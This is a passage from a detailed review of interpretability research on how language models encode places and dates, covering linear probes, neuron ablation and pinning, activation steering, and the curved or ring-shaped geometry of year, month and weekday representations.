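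A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models gave similar results. For English, German and Chinese, how straight the model's layout of years was predicted accuracy better than how the tokenizer split the dates, but for Arabic and Hausa, the splitting was the better predictor. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that these two languages are too few to represent all languages with little training text. Better models might also have both straighter layouts and more accurate answers without one causing the other.

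### Which places come out worst

Godey and colleagues give the most detailed account of where the maps are inaccurate. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, errors were largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and smallest around the latitudes of Europe and North America. They measured errors in squared degrees, which if anything understates how much more accurate the maps are in the north, because the same error in longitude covers only half the distance at Oslo's latitude that it does at the equator.

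Larger Pythia models had smaller errors on every continent, but the gap between continents didn't shrink much. Godey and colleagues also compared countries using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. In its usual form, for N countries with errors x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N Σ xᵢ),

where the upper sum runs over all ordered pairs. It is 0 if every country has the same error. The coefficient rose with model size, from which they conclude that larger models are more geographically biased.

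That conclusion is about relative errors. For example, a small model might have errors of 100 in one country and 300 in another, and a large model errors of 20 and 100. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.33, although the error falls in both countries and the gap between them shrinks from 200 to 80. So the result shows that the remaining error is spread more unevenly, but predictions may still have improved everywhere.

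Some of the unevenness may come from the probe rather than the language model. Ridge regression minimises the total error over the training places, and the world list has more places in English-speaking countries. For countries with only a few places on the list, the probe should therefore have a milder form of the problem Gurnee and Tegmark found when they left out whole countries. The ridge penalty also pulls predictions towards the average position, which adds the most error for remote regions such as Oceania. This pull is a less plausible explanation for South Asia, which isn't near the edge of the map. Fitting the probe to equal numbers of places from each region would help separate these causes, but Godey and colleagues didn't try that.

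### Thin coverage, obscure places and shared names

Thin coverage in the training text is the cause with the most direct evidence. Godey and colleagues counted country names in 3.5 million samples from the Pile, Pythia's training data, and found 15 million matches. Places in frequently mentioned countries tended to have smaller errors, but the correlation was mild, and in the smallest model it wasn't statistically significant. Frequently mentioned countries may also have more places on the list, which would by itself make the probe more accurate there.

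A place's population did not correlate with its error. This is only weak evidence against obscurity as a cause, because population is a poor measure of how much people write about a place in English. Oxford is much smaller than many Chinese cities that few English texts mention. Some indirect evidence suggests that obscurity matters. New York's little-known buildings had the lowest scores of any list, and Barenholtz's probes did worse on historical figures without a Wikipedia2Vec vector, who are presumably more obscure on average.

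A direct test would count how often the training text mentions each place. Godey and colleagues decided against this because place names are ambiguous. A simple search for Fully, a Swiss town on the list, would also count every use of the English adverb "fully". De Sabbata and colleagues found 77 places called San Lorenzo in Italy alone, as well as a Liverpool in New York and a Verona in New Jersey.

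Unlike the other causes, ambiguity limits what any model could do. No model can tell from the name "San Lorenzo" alone which of the 77 places is meant. Garg showed the same kind of limit in small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies. When the simulated data became less informative, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score the data allowed also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe still recovered about four fifths of the information available beyond a simple baseline, so its lower score doesn't show that the models' representations got worse.

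The same could be true of regions where many places share a name. Nobody has estimated the best possible score for the world list. Adding the region to each name, as De Sabbata and colleagues did, makes the names less ambiguous but also reveals part of the answer. A fairer test would compare unique and shared names within the same country, among places that appear about equally often in the training text.

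The evidence is even thinner for periods of history. Probes and seed axes do worst on dates outside the range used to build them, but that may be a limitation of the method as much as of the model. The published R² for historical figures is a single number covering three thousand years, so it can't show whether a model recalls the dates of ancient Greeks less accurately than those of Victorians, or does worse on people from countries that English texts seldom mention.

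## Does the model use this information when it writes?

As Gurnee and Tegmark accept, a probe can succeed on information that the model ignores. A line of algebra shows how. Suppose a later layer reads the activation h through a set of weights u, so that it receives uᵀh. Adding α times the probe's direction w to the activation changes this to

uᵀ(h + αw) = uᵀh + α(uᵀw).

If w is perpendicular to the weights of every later layer, the last term is always zero. The model then writes the same text regardless of h's component along w (if we ignore the rescaling that models apply before each layer). The probe's R² doesn't depend on u, so it is the same whether or not w is perpendicular to those weights.

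To show that a model uses this information when it writes, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its output changes. They can set part of an activation to zero (ablation), fix a neuron at each of a range of values, or add a multiple of a direction to the activation (steering). Each method needs a comparison, such as a random change of the same size, because a large enough change almost anywhere in a network will affect its output.

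### Pinning a single neuron

The MLP in each layer contains thousands of neurons. Roughly, a neuron multiplies the activation by its input weights to get a single number, then adds its output weights, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. Such a neuron might read a location or date from the residual stream or write one to it.

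Gurnee and Tegmark found some neurons that worked fairly well as probes themselves. Projecting activations onto a neuron's weights gave numbers that rose with the true coordinate or date for every type of entity on their lists. These weights came only from training the model to predict text, so Gurnee and Tegmark call the neurons "very strong evidence" that the model has learned and uses these features.

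The neurons were chosen using labelled places and dates, though. The smallest Llama-2 has about 350,000 neurons, and some presumably respond to particular regions or periods. A neuron that responds only to northern Europe could look like a latitude neuron.

A high correlation with dates doesn't require a neuron to follow individual years either. The time neuron that Gurnee and Tegmark held fixed, number 3610 in layer 19 of the smallest Llama-2, has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. If the works were spread evenly from 1950 to 2020, a neuron that was off for those from before 1985 and on for later ones would have a correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87, with their dates.

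For the pinning test, Gurnee and Tegmark used prompts of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19", so that the next token gives the decade. They held neuron 3610 at the same value on every token, repeated this for a range of values, and recorded the probabilities of the top five next tokens. Changing the neuron's value could change the model's prediction for all three works they tried (a song, a film and a book). They compared the results with those for nine other neurons in the same layer (0 to 8).

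This is direct evidence that the neuron can affect the dates the model gives. However, the test used only three titles, and a prompt that ends in "19" can't show whether the neuron distinguishes 1964 from 1967. The comparison is also lenient, because most of the nine other neurons probably have little to do with dates. They are effectively an arbitrary choice, since the numbering of neurons has no meaning. Neurons that respond to digits, or to songs and films in general, would have made a harder test.

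### Removing a neuron

Pinning can force a neuron to values it rarely takes, so it doesn't show what the neuron normally contributes. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, while running the smallest Llama-2 on Wikipedia articles about places and recent art and entertainment.

For each neuron, the table describes the ten contexts in which removing it raised the model's loss most. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true next token, so a rise of 2 means that p has fallen by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

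| Neuron | Rise in loss | True next tokens in the ten contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Space, layer 20, number 7573 | 1.76 to 2.11 | seven climate codes, two digits of temperatures, one month |
| Space, layer 20, number 7423 | 1.07 to 1.97 | "Europe" five times, "Western", "Southern", two digits of years, one fragment of a word |
| Time, layer 18, number 9387 | 1.25 to 2.25 | nine parts of song or album titles, one part of a name |
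| Time, layer 19, number 3610 | 0.81 to 1.08 | seven parts of titles, one part of a name, two digits of years |

All ten contexts for neuron 7573 concern climate, and all ten for neuron 7423 concern Europe, which is too consistent to be an accident. But the contexts don't suggest that the neurons respond to coordinates. The climate codes "Aw" and "Am" stand for tropical savanna and tropical monsoon in the Köppen classification. In five of the seven cases, the text has just named the climate, as in "tropical savanna climate (Köppen". The model could supply the code using a neuron that responds to anything tropical, without any information about the place's latitude.

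Neuron 7423 looks much like a label for Europe. For instance, removing it makes the model worse at predicting the word "Europe" in a sentence that calls Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. But Wikipedia names continents far more often than it requires a calculation with longitudes, so removing a genuine coordinate neuron might also hurt predictions most in sentences like this one.

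Most of the contexts for neuron 9387 are about pop singles from the early 1990s, and five give a full date between 1991 and 1993. The date is already in the text, and the model has to produce a title. The neuron may help narrow the choice to songs from the right period, or it may respond to that kind of music rather than to time.

Pinning neuron 3610 could change the predicted decade, but removing it had the smallest effect of the four neurons. Of the ten contexts where its removal hurt predictions most, only two involved the digits of a year. Perhaps the neuron mostly helps with titles, or other parts of the network make up for its absence, which interpretability researchers have seen before and call self-repair.

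These results cover four neurons in one model, and only the contexts where the loss rose most. Gurnee and Tegmark don't report the average rise in loss or compare these neurons with ordinary ones. They write that they "barely scratched the surface" of how models learn and use these representations.

### Moving a city

Later studies edited the whole activation instead of one neuron. *More than Correlation* (by Chen and four colleagues at Harvard) used two fairly small models, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters and DeBERTa-v2 with 1.5 billion. The researchers fitted probes for coordinates, then adjusted each city's activation in repeated steps:

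h_new = h − ∂L/∂h.

L is the probe's error, so each step changes the activation to bring the probe's prediction closer to the city's true location. Adding the gradient instead of subtracting it moves the prediction further away.

Another experiment used a classifier trained to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Editing the activations in earlier layers towards the true coordinates made the classifier more accurate, editing them in the opposite direction made it less accurate, and adding random noise made no difference.

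The comparison with noise shows that an arbitrary edit would not have the same effect, but the test has a flaw. The edit uses the city's true coordinates, so it inserts part of the answer into the activation. The residual stream can carry this information to the last layer, where the researchers' classifier can use it. Because the classifier is not part of GPT-Neo, its accuracy could rise even if the model never used coordinates when writing.

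The researchers then tested the model's own predictions with prompts of the form "[city and district] is located in the country of". They edited the activation at the last token of the city's name in layer 12 of GPT-Neo, using 80 steps. Moving the activation towards the true location raised accuracy by 0.0018, or fewer than two extra correct answers per thousand. Moving it away reduced accuracy by about 0.50, to nearly zero. The researchers suggest that extra spatial information hardly helped because the model was already close to its best, whereas removing it did serious damage.

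However, the two edits may differ greatly in size. With a squared-error loss, the gradient grows and shrinks with the probe's error. If each step towards the target cut the error by 10%, 80 steps would reduce it almost to zero and the activation would stop moving. If each step away raised the error by 10%, 80 steps would multiply it by about 2,000 and leave the activation far outside its normal range. A change that large would probably ruin the prediction whether or not the model used the direction. The first experiment included a comparison with random noise, but the study reports none for this one.

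Another test moved the model's representation of Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but its answer was still Japan. This test is more informative than measuring a general loss of accuracy because it checks a specific prediction about the edit's effect. However, a shift in labels from "Asia" to "South America" would have the same effect. Moving Tokyo only halfway could help show whether the system uses coordinates or labels. The midpoint between the two cities' coordinates is near the border of Kenya and Somalia, so a system that used coordinates should favour East Africa, while one that used labels might give Japan and Argentina similar scores.

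Researchers have also steered models' answers about positions given in the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, adding vectors just before the model answered could change where it said an object in a described scene was. This worked better for "left of" than for "in front of". Because the scene was invented, the experiment doesn't show that models use remembered geography in the same way.

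### Does a larger edit move the answer further?

If a direction encodes a year, a small step along it should change the model's answer by a few years, and a larger step should change it more. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) tested this in Llama-2 7B and 13B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. The questions, such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?", covered six numerical properties, including birth year, latitude, longitude and population.

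The study used partial least squares to find directions along which the activations vary together with a target. The target was the model's own answer, right or wrong, which ties the directions more closely to the output than a probe for true values would. For birth years in the 13-billion-parameter model, seven directions predicted the answer with an R² of 0.91.

They fitted the directions on 1,000 well-known entities per property and tested the edits on 100 others. For each test entity, they added one direction to the activations at 80 different strengths, in five neighbouring layers and on up to four tokens around the end of the name. They calculated the Spearman correlation between edit strength and the number in the model's answer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the correlation averaged 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.55 for longitude.

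Without an edit, this model correctly says that the philosopher Popper was born in 1902. Stronger positive edits along one of the directions change the answer to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and then 2012, while negative edits change it to 1882 and then 1880. Twenty-one settings produce only these eight years, and the answer often stays the same over several settings before it jumps.

The Spearman correlation for this sequence is 0.98, but coarse or erratic sequences can also have high correlations. If the 21 settings had produced only three answers (1850, 1900 and 1950, seven times each in that order), the correlation would still have been 0.94. Along another direction, negative edits moved the model's answer for Popper's birth year from 1887 to as early as 1619, then back to 1888 and 1815, and the correlation was still 0.91.

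Edits for population produced even larger jumps. A small increase raised the model's figure for the German town of Zittau from 40,000 people to 10 million, and the largest raised it to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the world. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that tokenization and the frequency of certain numbers in the training text may cause such jumps. They conclude that the effect here is monotonic but not linear.

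Another possible cause is the path of the edit. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering in a straight line can take activations through regions that normal activations don't occupy and produce unnatural output. Steering along the curve that normal activations follow avoided this. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* reports that moving activations along a curve fitted to release years changes the years that the smallest Llama-2 gives for songs, films and books.

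El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether the same kind of direction affects how a model compares two dates. They asked Llama 3 8B yes-or-no questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", using only people and places whose dates or latitudes the model could give correctly. They added a direction for birth year only to the last token of the second name and counted how many answers changed.

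For birth and death years, the edit changed clearly more answers than an edit along a random direction did, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. El-Shangiti and colleagues found a similar pattern for birth years in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For latitude, the difference was much smaller. With its best prompt, Llama 3 compared dates correctly about 75% of the time but latitudes only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the edit had little correct reasoning about latitude to disrupt.

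The experiment shows that a direction for birth year can influence an answer that doesn't contain a year. It doesn't show whether the influence depends on the strength of the edit, because El-Shangiti and colleagues counted any changed answer and did not explore different strengths. If the direction works like a timeline, the edit needed to reverse a comparison should grow with the gap between the two dates. Cristiano Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Lionel Messi in 1987, so moving Messi back by three years should be enough. Einstein was born 236 years after Newton, so reversing that comparison should take a much larger edit. Edits in one direction should also change answers only from "yes" to "no".

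### Does the edit change only the intended property?

When Heinzerling and Inui edited a model's representation of one property, its answers about other properties often changed too. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, the average correlation between the edit and the answer was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.53, so the edit was only slightly more effective on the intended property than on the others.

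Some of these side effects are reasonable. Someone born in 1957 rather than 1902 should also die later, and editing birth year in the larger model changed its answers about death year, with a correlation of 0.68. But unrelated properties shouldn't change together. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have shared directions for "small" and "large" numbers, which it turns into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. The larger model may combine shared directions with more specific ones.

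If the edited direction encodes large numbers in general, some of the edits that seem to move a person along a timeline may simply make the model answer with a larger number. Such a direction would still produce an orderly sequence of years, so the edits' side effects are the best available check on what was edited. In the smaller model, which most of the neuron experiments also used, this check leaves little evidence of a direction specific to dates.

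Other researchers have tried to change a model's answer about one property of a city without changing its answers about the others. *RAVEL* (2024) tests such edits with questions about the country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude of 3,552 cities. In an example from *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024), replacing Toronto's country features with Tokyo's should change the model's answer for Toronto's country to Japan but leave its answer for the continent as North America.

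*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, used the *RAVEL* questions about country, continent and language. The edit should change the answer in half of its tests and leave it unchanged in the rest. The results generally suggest that interventions can isolate these three properties. This is evidence that models use separate labels, because a model that worked out country and continent from a city's coordinates could hardly place Toronto in both Japan and North America. But a model could have coordinates as well, and *MIB* left out the questions about latitude and longitude.

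### Would changing a label have the same effect?

A direction made only of period labels can also move a date. Suppose a model has four perpendicular labels for people born around 1850, 1900, 1950 and 2000, and names the period whose label is strongest. A direction fitted to birth years would weaken the early labels and strengthen the late ones, for instance in the proportions −3, −1, 1 and 3. Take someone born in 1900, whose own label has a strength of 1 while the others are at 0. Adding α times the direction gives the labels these strengths:

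1850: −3α, 1900: 1 − α, 1950: α, 2000: 3α.

The answer stays at 1900 until α reaches 0.25, then changes to 2000. The 1950 label is never the strongest because the edit strengthens the 2000 label three times as much.

This simple version explains the plateaus and jumps but not the answers in between. As the edit grew, the model's answer for Popper's birth year moved from 1902 to 2012 through 1929, 1957, 1964 and 1968, which is some evidence against strictly perpendicular labels. But if the labels for neighbouring periods overlap, a growing edit can move the answer from one period to the next. In that case, the intervention is open to the same objection as the probes. None of these experiments determines how long a period each label covers.

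In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo2-7B phrases such as "In 1960 there". The model continues these with a past-tense verb, or with a present or future one if the year is late enough. The team trained a method to find a single direction in the model's activations such that copying its value from one phrase to another would change the tense to match. This worked at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. It is strong causal evidence, but only about a coarse label for whether the year is past.

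The experiment's controls are better than those in most of the earlier studies. The method found no such direction in a model with random weights, and neither randomly chosen directions nor copying from phrases without a year, such as "In summary there", worked. But in early layers, four-digit numbers that weren't dates worked over 90% of the time, so the direction there seems to respond to any number that looks like a year. The experiment also can't show whether the model places 1960 closer to 1970 than to 1700, because the tense has only two outcomes and a label that separated past years from all others would produce both.

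The same study found that models don't have one consistent current year. When van Adrichem and colleagues named a different year in the prompt, the models gave that year as the current one in 94.6% of cases, but the year at which their verbs changed tense moved to match in only 1.7%. If a single timeline controlled both, they would probably move together. The result concerns the present rather than the dates of people or songs, but it suggests that a direction that affects one kind of answer about time may not affect all of them.

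The evidence that models use these directions is stronger for dates than for places. Edits can move a birth year through several intermediate values and change comparisons between people, although in smaller models they also affect unrelated numbers. For places, the clearest results concern countries and continents. Edits meant to test for coordinates have had weak effects, with a correlation of only 0.55 for longitude, and they worked little better than edits along a random direction when Llama 3 compared latitudes. No published experiment appears to have shifted a model's representation of a town by a few degrees within its own country and checked whether the model's answers about the town's neighbours changed to match.

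## What shape do the representations have, and why would text produce it?

The plateaus and jumps in the steering experiments could arise because the activations for successive years lie on a curve, and steering in a straight line moves an activation off it. A high R² from a linear probe doesn't rule this out, because a weighted sum of an activation's components can track the year even along a curve, just as you can work out how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase from their height above the ground.

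A representation manifold is the curve or surface that activations trace as a continuous quantity varies. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines it through a function φ that assigns each value z, such as a year, a point φ(z) in activation space. Nearby values must have nearby points, and no two values may have the same point. A span of years therefore gives a curve with two ends, the months give a loop, and a region of the map gives a sheet. Each of these shapes can bend through many dimensions.

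Modell and colleagues also suggest why bending might help a model. Each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activation. If the years lay on a straight line, every weighted sum would have the form a + bz, where z is the year rescaled so that 1950 is 0 and 2020 is 1. Such a sum can only rise or fall as the years pass, so a neuron could respond to all years after 1960, but not to the 1960s alone. If the activation instead contained both z and z², the weighted sum z − z² would be 0 at both ends and highest in 1985, and a neuron could use it to pick out the middle of the period. They present this argument about what would be useful only as a working hypothesis.

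### From word counts to a curve

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Dhruva Karkada and four colleagues argue that such curves come from a regularity in text that they call translation symmetry. How often two years appear near each other depends only on the gap between them, after adjusting for how common each year is. For example, 1850 and 1860 should be as closely associated as 1950 and 1960.

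The argument starts with static word vectors. Methods like Word2Vec choose vectors whose dot products approximate

M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. If M depends only on the gap between two years, the shape of their vectors follows from algebra.

Let x run from 0 to 1 over the period. The natural coordinates of the vectors are patterns that keep their shape when each year's value is replaced by a sum of all the years' values, weighted by M (in technical terms, the eigenvectors of M). Cosines have this property. Two years at the same distance d on either side of x have the same weight, and their cosines add up to

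cos(k(x + d)) + cos(k(x − d)) = 2 cos(kd) cos(kx).

Summing over every distance gives cos(kx) again, multiplied by a constant.

The first and last years have neighbours on only one side. The simplest way to handle this is to reflect the series at its ends, so that a year just inside the period stands in for each missing year just outside it. This leaves only the patterns that are symmetric about both ends, which are cos(πx), cos(2πx), cos(3πx) and so on.

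The first of these falls steadily from 1 to −1. The best linear prediction of x from it is

1/2 − (4/π²) cos(πx).

Its covariance with x is −2/π², and the variances of x and the cosine are 1/12 and 1/2, so

R² = (2/π²)² / (1/12 × 1/2) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986.

For the years 1950 to 2020, this probe would place 1950 at about 1957 and 2020 at about 2013, with a typical error of 2.4 years.

The second coordinate falls and then rises again. Call the first coordinate u and the second v. Because cos(2πx) = 2cos²(πx) − 1, plotting one against the other gives the parabola

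v = 2u² − 1.

The years therefore lie along an obvious arch, although a linear probe predicts them with an R² of 0.986. Adding the second coordinate doesn't improve the prediction, because it has the same value for years equally far from the middle. Adding the third raises R² to 0.998.

Karkada and colleagues leave the ends open instead of reflecting them, and assume that M falls exponentially with the gap, as exp(−gap/σ), where a larger σ means that associations extend across longer gaps. The coordinates are still waves, but their frequencies depend on σ. When σ is much longer than the period, they approach the cosines above, and the first coordinate accounts for 61% of the variance among the vectors. By the same formulas, the first coordinate alone would predict the year with an R² of 0.95 if σ were half the length of the period, but only about 0.61 if σ were close to zero. The first coordinate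 therefore works well as a timeline only if associations between years extend over a large part of the period.

### Do real texts and models fit?

Besides translation symmetry, the proofs assume that the years or places are evenly spaced and that the vectors have enough entries to reproduce M exactly. To test the results, Karkada and colleagues built word vectors from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. For both months and years, co-occurrence depended mainly on the gap between them and fell roughly exponentially as it grew. The years from 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curve, with kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those wars.

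The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, traced a similar curve on prompts such as "In the year 1776". However, years that shared their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, also had similar activations, because Gemma processes a year one digit at a time.

The evidence for places is weaker. The researchers used the names of the 48 contiguous American states. Because the states aren't evenly spaced, the researchers calculated the predicted patterns numerically, with constants chosen by eye. In the word vectors and in Gemma, the leading patterns varied slowly across the map, as predicted, but the researchers judged the match visually. They also left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the others. The test didn't cover towns within a state.

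Their most surprising result is that the months still formed a circle in the right order after they set M to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together no more often than chance, and rebuilt the vectors. They left out May because it is also a verb. They attribute the circle to the many other words that depend on the season. "Ski" appears more with December and "beach" more with August, and these associations are enough to put the months in order. Ten strongly seasonal words sufficed, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not.

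This complicates Avery, Goldstone and Jones's conclusion that traditional word-association models can reproduce a map only if place names co-occur. Months evidently don't need to co-occur, at least in a text as large as Wikipedia. Barenholtz's deletions suggest that something similar may be true of places, because word vectors kept most of their geographical information when any one category of words was deleted.

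Distance probably isn't the only thing that affects which places are mentioned together. Texts may well mention Strasbourg more often with Paris, 400 km away, than with Karlsruhe, 70 km away but in Germany. In an appendix, Karkada and colleagues add yes-or-no attributes to their model of the seasons and find that the attributes and the seasons occupy separate directions. By the same reasoning, word statistics could give a language model both coordinates and country labels, so the theory is a reason to expect coordinates but not evidence against labels.

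Modell and colleagues make an assumption about the activations rather than the text. They assume that when two values are a small distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their activations is roughly 1 − cd², for some constant c. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so a short step along the curve has length of about √(2c) × d. Adding up these steps shows that length along the curve should be proportional to time elapsed.

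They tested this on written years from the 20th century in GPT-2, after using a sparse autoencoder to separate the part of the activation that represents the year. The order of the years along the curve matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99. But distance along the curve was not proportional to elapsed time, because recent years lay further apart. When they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), using the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation between distance along the curve and the difference in these values rose to 0.99. On that scale, the stretch from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as the stretch from 1900 to 1909.

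They chose the logarithm after a plain calendar scale had failed, so it needs testing on another model or period. The logarithm also doesn't fit well with translation symmetry, under which a nine-year gap should count the same at either end of the century. Both studies used years written in the prompt, not dates the model had to recall.

### Quantities that wrap around

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues, including Gurnee and Tegmark, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its axes splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could fail this test if they varied independently. A circle passes because knowing a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions.

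Engels and colleagues looked for such features in GPT-2 by grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters and scoring each cluster for irreducibility. The cluster for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the 20th century 15th, and the one for months 28th. In each, the activations formed a ring in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had rings for weekdays and months.

A ring of years is odd because 1999 doesn't lead back to 1900. The cosine example offers an explanation, since the two leading coordinates of an open sequence form an arch, which can look like part of a ring. When Modell and colleagues plotted the same GPT-2 years in three dimensions, they saw a winding curve that they compared to a timeline.

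Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the rings, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers fitted a circular probe, which predicts two numbers for day α,

cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7).

They then moved the named day's activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a question about the other day. The circle therefore carries most of the information about the day that these models need. But GPT-2 also has these circles, and it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

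Longitude also wraps around, so when a probe predicts it as a single number, places close together across the date line have very different labels. Fiji, near 178° east, and Samoa, near 172° west, are 10 degrees apart, but their labels, 178 and −172, differ by 350. If a model represented longitude θ as a perfect circle, its coordinates would be cos θ and sin θ. For places spread evenly around the world, the weighted sum of these that best predicts θ would be 2 sin θ (in radians), with an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61. It would put Fiji at 4° east, roughly the longitude of Brussels.

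Gurnee and Tegmark fitted longitude as a single number and still got high scores, presumably because few of their places lie in the middle of the Pacific. If places were spread evenly over 270 degrees of longitude and the rest were empty, a linear probe would get an R² of 0.90 even if the model represented longitude as a perfect circle. Their scores can't show whether Llama-2 represents longitude as a line or a circle. A probe can avoid this problem by predicting the cosine and sine of longitude separately, or by predicting a point on a globe, as Konkol and colleagues did with word vectors. Feuerstein and colleagues saw hints of a circle in commercial embedding models.

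The same issue may affect a result about written dates. Bhatia and colleagues found that linear probes usually recovered the year better than the month or day, and they suggest that months and days depend more on the date's language and format. But part of the low score for months could arise because the probe is linear. If a model placed the twelve months evenly around a plain circle, December would be next to January, so a linear probe for the numbers 1 to 12 could reach an R² of at most 0.63.

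### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues had some evidence that Mistral uses the space between the seven points for the days of the week, which a smooth curve drawn through those points wouldn't show by itself. "Very late on Monday" shifted the activation towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" shifted it towards Sunday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They drew a ring through the average activations for the seven days and moved a weekday's activation around it in equal steps at layer 2. The steps hardly changed the activations in later layers when they were near a day, but changed them rapidly between days. Steering at layer 28, near the output, changed the model's predictions more smoothly, so a smooth response to steering in a late layer is poor evidence for a continuous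 representation in earlier layers.

Next, they looked for text that would put an activation between two days. Clock times, as in "It was {time} on {day}", moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. The researchers also asked the model to predict the hour a train would leave on a given day. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the answer, while an equally large push off the ring changed it by one or two hours. In natural web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

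The weekday ring therefore looks like seven labels in calendar order, similar to the arrangement Prieto and colleagues produced for months from yes-or-no features alone. Years may be different. Predicting text rarely requires a day between Monday and Tuesday, but a model that is unsure of a song's date might benefit from an activation between two decades. Nobody appears to have run the same tests on the dates of songs or the positions of towns, so a smooth curve through those activations may also only connect separate labels.

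### Which functions of the year can a probe read?

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, by Alexander Modell, first author of the 2025 study, looked for such curves in the smallest Llama-2, using the original lists of artworks and American places. With these lists, the model has to recall each item's date or location.

An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year z. The Manifold Probe also chooses its target. In the first stage, it looks for a function f(z) that a weighted sum of the activation x can predict well, by making

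Σ (f(zᵢ) − wᵀxᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f J(f)

as small as possible. The first term is the prediction error, the second is the usual ridge penalty, and J(f) penalises functions that bend sharply. Without a further condition, the best choice would be f = 0, which is trivial to predict, so the method requires f to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then looks for another function uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

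The second stage works in the opposite direction. For each function f_k, a regression finds the direction u_k along which the activations move as f_k changes. Together, these give the curve

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

The directions u_k can differ from the probe's weights w, because u_k describes how the activation changes with the year, while good weights must avoid interference from everything else in the activation.

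Modell fitted the probe on half of each list and scored it on the other half, adding functions at each layer until their R² on the test half stayed below zero. As in the original study, the scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. For artworks, the function the probe read best was very close to the year itself at every layer. The method was free to choose any smooth function, so this result supports Gurnee and Tegmark's choice of target. For places, three functions stood out from the rest, and the best of them had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude, so this model encodes that function more readably than either coordinate.

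To interpret the functions, Modell used Varimax to rotate the five best for time and the 32 best for places. Varimax makes each rotated function as close to zero as possible over most of its range. After rotation, the time functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many of the place functions responded mainly to a single state.

Functions that each cover one decade or state don't show that Llama-2 stores decades and states as labels, because the Varimax rotation could produce them from a smooth curve. In the cosine example, −cos(2πx) is highest in the middle of the period and lowest at both ends. Adding more cosines in suitable proportions gives a narrower peak at any date you choose. Waves that span the whole period and bumps that each cover one decade can therefore describe the same set of directions, and Varimax tends to produce the bumps.

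The scores also don't show whether the model stores dates as separate decade labels or as coordinates. The five rotated time functions have R² values between 0.34 and 0.44 at layer 16. These would be close to 1 if the model knew every work's decade and stored it as a separate label, but uncertainty about a work's date would lower the scores for both labels and coordinates.

### Steering along the curve

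Modell then tested whether the curve affects what the model writes. The test used 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, and a prompt asking for each work's release year. At the last token of the title, the edit replaced the activation x with

x + 100 φ(z),

where z was the target year and φ a three-dimensional version of the curve. Repeating this for 70 target years in each of 32 layers gave 2,240 edits per work, or about 3.1 million altogether. An edit counted as effective to the extent that it raised the probability of an answer within two years of the target.

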